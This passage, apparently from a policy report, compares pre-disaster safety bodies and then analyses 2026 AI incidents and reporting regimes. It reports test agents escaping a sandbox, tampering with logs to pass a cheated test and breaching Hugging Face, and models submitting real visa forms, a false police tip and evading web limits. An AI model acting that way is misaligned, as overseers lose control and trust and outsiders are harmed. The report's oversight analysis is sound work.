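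Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how the worry spread among molecular biologists over the next three years. Participants at a 1973 conference learned that a newly discovered enzyme could splice together DNA from different sources, and they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to appoint an advisory committee on recombinant DNA, meaning DNA joined from different organisms.

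Scientists universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. NIH created the advisory committee that October. In December, NIH (1974) told Berg that it had quickly agreed to support his planned conference but had to follow federal rules on advisory committees before setting one up.

Nobody had come to harm from recombinant DNA, but Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". The scientists had frightening examples in mind. Around 1960, researchers had discovered SV40 in batches of polio vaccine. Several million people had received contaminated vaccine, although the available evidence did not suggest that it raised their risk of cancer. Some of the NIH virologists whom Berg consulted worked in a building dedicated to colleagues who had died of infections they caught through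 their research.

The committee's power grew and then shrank, according to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). NIH issued safety guidelines in 1976, and in 1988 the committee approved its first human gene transfer study, whose researchers had been reluctant to give it safety information it had asked for. In 1997 the committee lost its power of approval to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator.

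The committee started to include summaries of harmful events in its minutes only in 1997, when it was more than twenty years old. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died while taking part in a gene transfer trial, and investigators found several weaknesses in the oversight of such research. NIH then moved the committee's advice to an earlier stage of the review process, and in 2004 NIH opened a public database of trials. Even in this case, a death prompted some of the changes that made it easier to learn from trials.

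By 2018 the committee had reviewed just 3 of the 275 gene therapy proposals submitted since NIH last narrowed its role, according to RAPS (2018), an association of regulatory specialists. Wilson, a gene therapy researcher and one of the people the committee oversaw, called its oversight essential to the field's development in *The RAC Retires after a Job Well Done*, but agreed that it was time for the committee to step down. In 2019 NIH replaced it with one that advised on new biotechnologies in general. NIH also planned to take the public database offline, according to the medical writer Young.

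It is unclear whether the replacement still exists. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook* says the government terminated it in June 2025 to save money. But NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* includes a charter filed that September. The charter puts the yearly cost at about $208,000 plus less than one full-time employee's time. Under the charter, the committee expires after two years unless the government renews it.

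### Centres for sharing warnings

In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting essential services such as banking, power and telephones, most of which were privately owned. The government then asked each industry to set up an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. Some had formed by 1999, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. The White House's advisory committee on telecommunications, NSTAC, describes an ISAC as a private body that gathers reports of weaknesses and intrusions, removes sensitive details and passes the lessons to the industry. Telephone companies gave the job to a coordinating centre they already had.

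The United States had not suffered a disastrous cyberattack before the directive, but the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City had led officials to review how vulnerable the country's infrastructure was, and they extended the review to computer networks. FS-ISAC, the centre for financial companies, says the centres' work expanded to include physical threats after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

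ISACs do well on permanence and on separation from punishment, since they cannot penalise anyone. They do worse on access, because they depend on what companies choose to share. When the centres began, officials and companies had to consider whether sharing could lead to antitrust cases, lawsuits or criminal investigations. No one has to respond to an ISAC's warning. The centres work much like NASA's reporting system for pilots, but without an investigation board to take up the most serious cases.

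### Alarm at a success

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in 1978. Nothing had gone wrong, but many people worried about what doctors and scientists might do next with human embryos. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which in 1984 recommended a new public authority. Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) in 1990, which began licensing clinics and embryo research the following year.

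The authority has real power, since people who break the licensing rules can face up to ten years in prison, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*. It also survived a 2006 government proposal to replace it with a broader regulator. But it fails the test of separation, because it licenses the same clinics whose mistakes it would need to hear about. Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose* argues that the authority exists mainly to ensure respect for the human embryo, with protection for patients as an additional benefit. Learning from mistakes was therefore not its main purpose. The authority shows that a government can create a strong regulator before a disaster, but it is not a learning institution.

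The UK's AI Safety Institute also followed a technical success, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the release "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Ministers mentioned that chatbots had encouraged some people to do harmful things, but they justified the institute mainly by what more advanced systems might do.

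The UK government moved quickly. It launched a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 (Infosecurity Magazine). On 26 October, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the taskforce would become a permanent institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute opened a week later, during an international summit, with the support of several leading AI companies. In a progress report, its chair recalled that his department had employed one AI researcher in June 2023 (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

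The institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or deceiving the people in charge of the model. It also does safety research and shares its findings. The founding plan said the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Companies would share information voluntarily. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

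Like an investigation board, the institute has no role in punishment, and it has the technical staff that many advisory committees lack. But its founders gave it no power to demand access to a model, and no company had to respond to its findings. Unlike an investigation board, it mainly studies possible failures rather than past ones. This makes sense for a technology whose worst accidents have not happened, but tests cannot reveal causes that nobody thought to test for.

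### What took the place of a disaster

The table gives the main substitute for a disaster in each case. The third column shows the time from the event or first warning that started the process.

| Body | Main substitute for a disaster | Time to creation | Strongest power | Basis of that power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air accident inspector (UK) | Many small crashes, and the army's own need for pilots and aircraft | About 3 years | Summon people and examine wreckage | Act of Parliament |
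| Recombinant DNA committee (US) | Alarm among scientists | About 3 years | Approve gene therapy studies, until 1997 | NIH's research funding |
| ISACs (US) | Officials' fear of cyberattacks, after a bombing | About 4 years | None over companies | Presidential directive |
| HFEA (UK) | The first IVF birth | 12 years | License clinics and research | Act of Parliament |
| AI Safety Institute (UK) | The release of ChatGPT | About 1 year | None over companies | Ministers' decision |

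Most of these substitutes gave someone with authority a reason to act before the public demanded it. The army had its own reason to investigate crashes because it was losing men and machines in them. The US government relied on private telephone and power networks. The biologists had no authority, but NIH paid for much of their research and could act on their advice without a new law.

Examples from other fields also helped by making an unfamiliar danger easier to imagine, but they can mislead. Hiroshima was a poor guide to the risks of gene splicing, and a truck bomb has little in common with an intrusion into a bank's computers.

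An industry might also support an early safety body to avoid harsher laws, but these five cases offer little evidence of that. The biologists did want to keep governing themselves. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of their 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, told the participants that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to. But their warning about their research attracted politicians. Congress, states and towns debated bills to control laboratory research, and opponents asked courts to stop it. Fredrickson thinks the scientists put their freedom at risk by restricting themselves. A company deciding whether to publicise a danger in its own product could reasonably draw the same lesson. The clearest attempt to protect an industry through self-regulation, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, came after Bhopal.

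### Weak powers in calm times

A sceptic could accept all five cases and still object that bodies created in calm times can only give advice. This is true of the ISACs and the AI Safety Institute, and of NIH's committee in its last two decades. The HFEA is an exception, but its power is a regulator's. Britain's air accident inspectors could compel evidence, but they got that power after hundreds of wartime deaths. None of the five was a learning institution that could compel evidence before anyone had died.

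However, some bodies founded after disasters, such as WANO and the Center for Offshore Safety, have also been weak, so a disaster does not guarantee strong powers. The sceptic would need to show that bodies founded in calm times are weaker on average. Five cases, chosen because they are well known, are not enough to settle that.

Legislation seems to explain the difference in powers better than whether a disaster had happened. The two British bodies with legal powers of compulsion got them from Parliament, and both waited years for them. Ministers could set up the AI Safety Institute in months because they didn't ask Parliament for new powers. NIH's committee was an intermediate case, since NIH could use its funding to make researchers comply. That was quicker than passing a law, but NIH could later take the power away just as easily.

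A weak body can also gain powers later, as the air accident investigators did between 1915 and 1922. But frequent accidents showed why their work mattered. NIH's committee had very few such accidents, and it lost its power of approval two years before Gelsinger died.

### Disasters that never happened

If a learning institution prevents a disaster, nobody can point to the disaster it prevented. No epidemic has come out of a recombinant DNA laboratory. The committee and its guidelines may have prevented one, or the danger may always have been small. Some evidence for the second explanation existed before the committee did. At a first conference at Asilomar in January 1973, experts reviewed the viruses that laboratories were studying and found no case of one causing cancer in humans. But they did not discuss the new hybrids that led to the later pause.

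This uncertainty makes bodies created before a disaster easy to cut. A committee that has reviewed only 3 of 275 proposals looks unnecessary, even if its earlier reviews taught researchers to design safer trials. A body founded after a disaster can remind politicians of what happened without it.

The historical record also underrepresents learning bodies that were created before a disaster and worked. Historians write about Three Mile Island and the institute that followed it, but a modest committee that prevented a disaster may leave only its minutes. Proposals that failed in calm times are just as easy to miss, so nobody can tell from the known cases how likely an early proposal is to succeed.

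## What happens now after an AI incident?

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the NTSB takes charge of the investigation, and the airline must preserve the wreckage and records. AI has no equivalent investigator, and in two well-documented cases from 2026, the company whose models had misbehaved ran the main investigation and decided how much of it to publish.

### The breach of Hugging Face

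In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack software. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and had tried to cut them off from the internet. The models got onto the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

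Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, apparently without knowing whose AI was responsible. An alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its models had caused the breach.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams noticed an agent (a model that acts on its own) exchanging messages with other agents through an unapproved channel, and saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. In early July heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders of that response did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI also had a monitoring system, but was not running it on these tests. In its current form, the system would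 have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

Aviation had a similar failure in 1974, when United's warning about the approach to Dulles never reached TWA. In OpenAI's case, the warning didn't get from one team to another within the same company.

### Six days on the premises

OpenAI investigated the breach itself, with the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike as an adviser. It also invited two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved. Three people from these groups worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The groups published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its technical report.

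Some of the outside investigators' findings reflected badly on OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote that about 1,200 agents had used the unapproved message board, and that agents had tried to tamper with logs so that the test would accept their cheating. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

Their investigation was still much narrower than one by the NTSB. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, and on the models rather than the managers. It was not designed to explain why the warning in May went unheeded, which OpenAI says it is still reviewing. The NTSB, by contrast, spent much of its investigation of the Potomac collision examining why the FAA had left a dangerous helicopter route open for years. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish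 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left some matters undisclosed.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked OpenAI in July for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted it to release the details for the industry to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI's technical report at least partly met the request for details.

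OpenAI paused one stage of training for its newest models and extended its monitoring to tests of its most capable ones. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These changes are substantial and sensible, but OpenAI chose them itself, and no reporting rule required an outsider to check that they worked.

### Prosecutors arrive first

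California has had a law on incidents at AI companies, SB 53, since 2025, but officials said the breach did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did notify European Union authorities.

State attorneys general acted without waiting for a report. On 3 August, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI, asking it to preserve its records and suggesting that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Dempsey, *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*). Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August, and California followed on 30 September. At about the same time, news reports suggested that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November, California's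 attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026).

Prosecutors can compel evidence, which METR and Redwood could not. But they are investigating whether OpenAI broke the law, and they may keep what they learn confidential for years or settle without publishing it. Other developers need to know much sooner which safeguards failed.

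### Visa forms and a false tip

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a less serious set of cases on 9 October. In one test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) dates one to May and 19 to August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

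In another test, Anthropic asked a model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, and the police found it only after Anthropic told them to look (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

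Anthropic detected the false tip in late September and told the police on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police criticised the delay, most of which came before Anthropic noticed the tip. Better monitoring of Anthropic's own tests would have helped. A stricter reporting deadline would not have helped much, because such deadlines normally start when a company learns of an incident.

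Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds. Models submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web access. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations.

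Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds, but Anthropic's account is harder to check without the names. The public learned about the visa applications from a State Department official.

Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic in August about the incidents it had disclosed in July. In a second letter, he complained that the company had not released the logs he wanted and had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised environment (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). As an individual member of Congress, Casar cannot compel Anthropic to answer.

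Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI had described much the same problem in August. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A reader has to notice this pattern by comparing the two AI companies' websites, whereas in the nuclear industry INPO's analysts would look for it across companies and tell every member what to do about it.

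### What the rules require

The main rules apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the legal definitions. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and borrows California's definition of a "critical safety incident". An earlier version of the act would have tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The EU's AI Act has its own definition, and developers can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply. The fifth row covers voluntary federal guidance from October 2026.

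| Rule | What to report | To whom | How fast | Near misses? | Who investigates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model; some deception of the developer | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly no, though deception counts without harm | No independent investigation required |
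| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Same as California | No independent investigation required |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | EU AI Office for general-purpose models; national authorities for high-risk systems | "Without undue delay" for general-purpose models; 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems | No | The company |
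| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days; 5 for cybersecurity breaches | No separate duty | The company |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (US) | Control incidents | The three agencies | No binding deadline | Yes | The company |

The California definition helps explain why officials did not require a report on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far from catastrophic. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because agents tried to tamper with logs. But it covers only deception of the developer that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, and it excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. It would be hard to show that models cheating on a hacking test met that standard.

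Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The EU's rules worked better in this case. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of an incident depends on harm that has already happened. If OpenAI had caught its agents on the open internet an hour before they reached another company, it could have learned nearly as much but would probably have had no duty to report.

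### When the system is the intruder

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, from preparing for incidents to reporting them. They are mainly for organisations that train or test capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA is the government's cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

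Its main concept is the control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed action that compromises its operator's limits or oversight. This differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which somebody attacks a computer system, because the AI system itself crosses the boundary. A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An attacker tricking a model into misbehaving does not count, because the model was following someone's instructions.

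By this definition, OpenAI had control incidents by late May, when its agents first reached the internet without permission. Hoefer thinks the visa applications also look like a control incident. No law in the table would clearly have required anyone to report either.

The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment and be about to use it when a monitor stops the run. The company could then fix the flaw before it harmed anyone, and other companies could check whether they had it too.

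According to Hoefer, the guidance recommends that companies preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep logs that are hard to alter, and look for root causes before restarting. It also offers channels for sharing information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. An investigation board would want nearly the same things. But companies can ignore the guidance, and those with the most embarrassing incidents have the strongest reason to ignore it.

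### The White House channel

On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its leaders told Curi and colleagues. Their statement mentioned a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading AI companies, but no penalty for failing to disclose an incident.

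The task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The process would cover more than the agencies' guidance does, including cases where users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In early November, Hoefer said the government was still building this system. The White House has called reporting compulsory but has not yet said publicly what companies must report, what happens to the reports or how it would punish a company that hides an incident.

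Who receives the reports also matters. The task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies, and their statement told companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement. Pilots were similarly wary of reporting their mistakes to the FAA, which could penalize them, and the FAA eventually handed its reporting system to NASA. AI companies may well report only what they expect to become public anyway.

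### Seven repairs

The most specific proposals for fixing these rules are in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. It makes seven recommendations to US states and the EU.

GovAI wants to expand the reporting rules for companies to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Both of the 2026 cases arose in testing, before any customer was involved.

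GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. To make these possible, it recommends rules on which data developers must preserve and more reliable ways for outsiders to trace an agent to its operator. Such tracing would have helped Hugging Face in July, when it could not identify an intruder. If the preservation rules had existed, the attorneys general would not have needed to send their first letter.

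The brief's sixth recommendation is to try safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. OpenAI received the letter from 15 attorneys general 13 days after it acknowledged the breach, and California sued it less than four months later. Hoefer points out that a report useful to engineers, with details of what failed and who knew, is just as useful to a plaintiff. So far lawsuits have not stopped disclosure, since both companies published reports of further incidents after the attorneys general wrote. But the lawsuits may have made companies less willing to share logs.

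A safe harbour could also protect a company that deserves to be sued. Aviation limits this problem by excluding crimes and accidents from its protection for pilots. An AI version could protect reports of near misses but not reports of breaches that harmed someone, although companies would then lose protection in the cases where investigators most needed them to be candid.

Finally, GovAI recommends that developers plan fixes for what failed, that someone check whether they made those fixes, and that the lessons reach the whole industry. INPO does all three for nuclear plants. Neither California's law nor the EU's rules require developers to share lessons routinely with one another.

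The strongest practical objection to reporting near misses is that there would likely be so many of them. Dempsey mentions one account that put the number of incidents at several AI companies in the tens of thousands. METR has suggested that companies log every such incident but investigate only the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Chemical Safety Board already works this way, though mostly because it cannot afford to do more.

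*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, also treats the sorting of incident reports as an early choice that will shape California's system for years. The report is more favourable to SB 53 than GovAI is, and describes the law as a way to gather evidence. The state trusts companies to manage risks and disclose what they find, then checks their claims. But the report concludes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to build its capacity to evaluate AI systems.

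A more basic problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues, is that no two systems record the same things. They found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting, and no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, so they drafted monitoring guidelines and a reporting template. Automatic monitoring would not be enough even if every company adopted it. In research they cite on generative AI cloud services, people reported 38 percent of the incidents.

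AI incidents are also harder to count than aviation incidents. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could count as one incident, because they had one cause, or as 20. The breach of Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, several models and more than one victim. Until regulators agree on a unit, a rise in reported incidents could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous or only that the counting method has changed.

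### Public databases

Several public databases already collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts them from anyone and includes alleged "near harm" as well as harm. Another, AIAAIC, also takes public submissions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for reports of harm.

The OECD's monitor separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models over security concerns. The OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) classifies the event as a hazard because no harm had occurred but the government's order made it more than background information.

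These databases are good at showing the range of things that go wrong. They can record harms that a developer would not notice, such as bad advice from a chatbot to someone who then complains to a newspaper. Researchers can use them to look for recurring failures, and companies may behave better if they know outsiders are keeping a list. The databases do not need anyone's permission to operate, so they would be harder for an unfriendly government to close than an official board.

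Incident databases are a weak source on the causes and frequency of incidents. Their editors cannot demand a company's logs or interview its engineers, so an entry about Hugging Face can contain only what the companies and their invited investigators chose to publish. Newspapers also cover strange and frightening cases more than routine ones. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for sorting incidents by cause or harm, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection.

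For 81 days, none of them could have detected the false tip in Philadelphia. Anthropic did not know until late September that its model had sent the tip, and the police did not know they had received it until Anthropic told them in October.

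## What would an INPO or an NTSB for AI look like?

An INPO for AI would be a body through which developers inspect one another and act on one another's mistakes. An NTSB for AI would be a public office that investigates serious failures and can demand the evidence. Most of the bodies that companies and legislators proposed in 2026 would instead test models before release or license others to do so. Such tests are useful, but the breach of Hugging Face happened during a test, and a developer whose model has passed can still fail to notice what its agents are doing.

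### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest thing AI has to an operator institute is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers that coordinates their work on managing risks. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. By April 2026, every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI was a member, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

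Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, writes that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. On paper, INPO lacks them too. INPO is stronger because of its inspections, grades and binding warnings, and the Forum has no comparable programme. An agreement to share information also depends on what each company notices. OpenAI's own teams did not share the warning of May 2026 with one another, so an association of companies could hardly have shared it.

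### A FINRA for AI

Thomas wants Congress to turn the Forum into a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA because they must join to trade securities, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can reject FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A similar organisation for AI would hold every developer to the same standard, so none would lose customers by being careful.

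The idea spread quickly. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Google adopted the structure in a June white paper. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar body to open before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop a plan for a regulator that would be modelled on FINRA and report to the SEC. The president's chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

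Google has proposed that companies submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Taking part would be voluntary at first and would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

A FINRA for AI would be a poor substitute for an INPO in one respect, because its staff would have to ask engineers what went wrong and then help decide whether to penalise their employer. That conflict led the FAA to hand its reporting system to NASA. Thomas would reduce the conflict by separating enforcement staff from the technical staff who design tests, and by sending disputes to a process meant to fix problems rather than punish them. The government supervisor would handle the largest fines and suspensions. An engineer might still hesitate to volunteer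 a mistake to a body that could suspend the company's main product.

The part of his plan closest to INPO is a committee of safety officers, one or more from each developer, who could report emerging risks directly to the organisation's board. He borrows the idea from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid. Officers who approve safety evaluations might also need a licence from the organisation. They could keep the licence if they changed employers, which would make it easier for them to refuse to approve something unsafe.

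Critics of self-regulation worry most about who pays. Nguyen and colleagues compare developers funding their own evaluators with the credit-rating agencies of 2008, whose customers were the companies they rated. They would let industry pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining "safe". Thomas would instead charge the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. He also wants independent board members to outnumber industry ones by two or three seats. Utility executives fill most of INPO's board, so a majority of outsiders is evidently not essential, though INPO has a separate regulator watching the same plants.

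### The accord and its auditors

The administration took a lighter approach in September. President Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on the 29th, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with the executives that day and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

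The commitments became more specific on 3 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will presumably apply. The accord does include Musk's SpaceX, which has an AI division.

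An auditor checks whether a company does what it has promised. INPO's evaluators do that too, but they also carry what they learn at one plant to the next. Unless the new standards require something similar, six companies could hire six auditors, and each could find the same weakness without knowing that the others had found it too.

### Embedded assessors

Some outsiders already have more access to an AI company than an auditor is likely to get. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside an AI company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, one of the groups that examined the Hugging Face breach, would have such access. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators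 see less and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

This improves on the access that Nguyen and colleagues described in July, which companies granted one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. An assessor who works inside a company between releases can see whether staff follow up an alert, which a test of a finished model cannot show. METR now works inside two rival companies, so it could in principle notice a fault they share, as INPO's analysts do for reactors. How much it could tell one company about the other would depend on what each treats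 as confidential.

This arrangement is weaker than the bank comparison suggests, however. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss examiners placed there by a regulator. Nguyen and colleagues suggest tying several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to models that a company uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw.

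### Would INPO's conditions hold?

AI developers are hurt by each other's failures to some extent. Within two days of OpenAI admitting that its models had breached Hugging Face, members of Congress had introduced two bills that would restrict all frontier AI developers. But unlike most of the utilities that founded INPO, an AI developer may gain customers when a rival has to stop. Anthropic abandoned a safety commitment in 2026 because it saw little sense in keeping it alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Thomas). Thomas adds that OpenAI had responded to the same pressure by shortening its safety tests.

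AI developers have no mutual liability. Reactor operators must pay for one another's accidents, but no law makes Google pay for one at OpenAI. Thomas discusses a proposal to link developers in a similar way. They could join private governing bodies certified by the government, and members would get protection from some lawsuits. If one member's failure led the government to decertify the body, all of them would lose that protection, so each would have a reason to check on the others before and after joining. Thomas objects that the plan also allows small specialist bodies, in which a member would have few peers to answer to.

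Thomas is also doubtful about ordinary insurance. Private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. Cyber insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, and eventually succeeded by requiring basic precautions such as prompt software updates. That may be more encouraging for AI than Thomas allows, because some of the failures of 2026 were also basic. OpenAI, for instance, had not switched on its monitoring system for the tests that led to the breach.

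An AI institute would also lack the kind of support the NRC gave INPO at Peach Bottom. The US government has restricted AI models, but unpredictably. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a model called Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. In August, five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards and basic questions about the executive order on voluntary reviews before release, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. A company that cannot predict what the government would do about a fault has less reason to heed a private warning about it.

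Thomas thinks the best supervisor would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. The SEC has more experience supervising such bodies but lacks the technical staff. Since the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of independent agencies, he no longer sees much point in choosing a supervisor for its independence. He relies instead on the private organisation's board, whose members a president could not remove.

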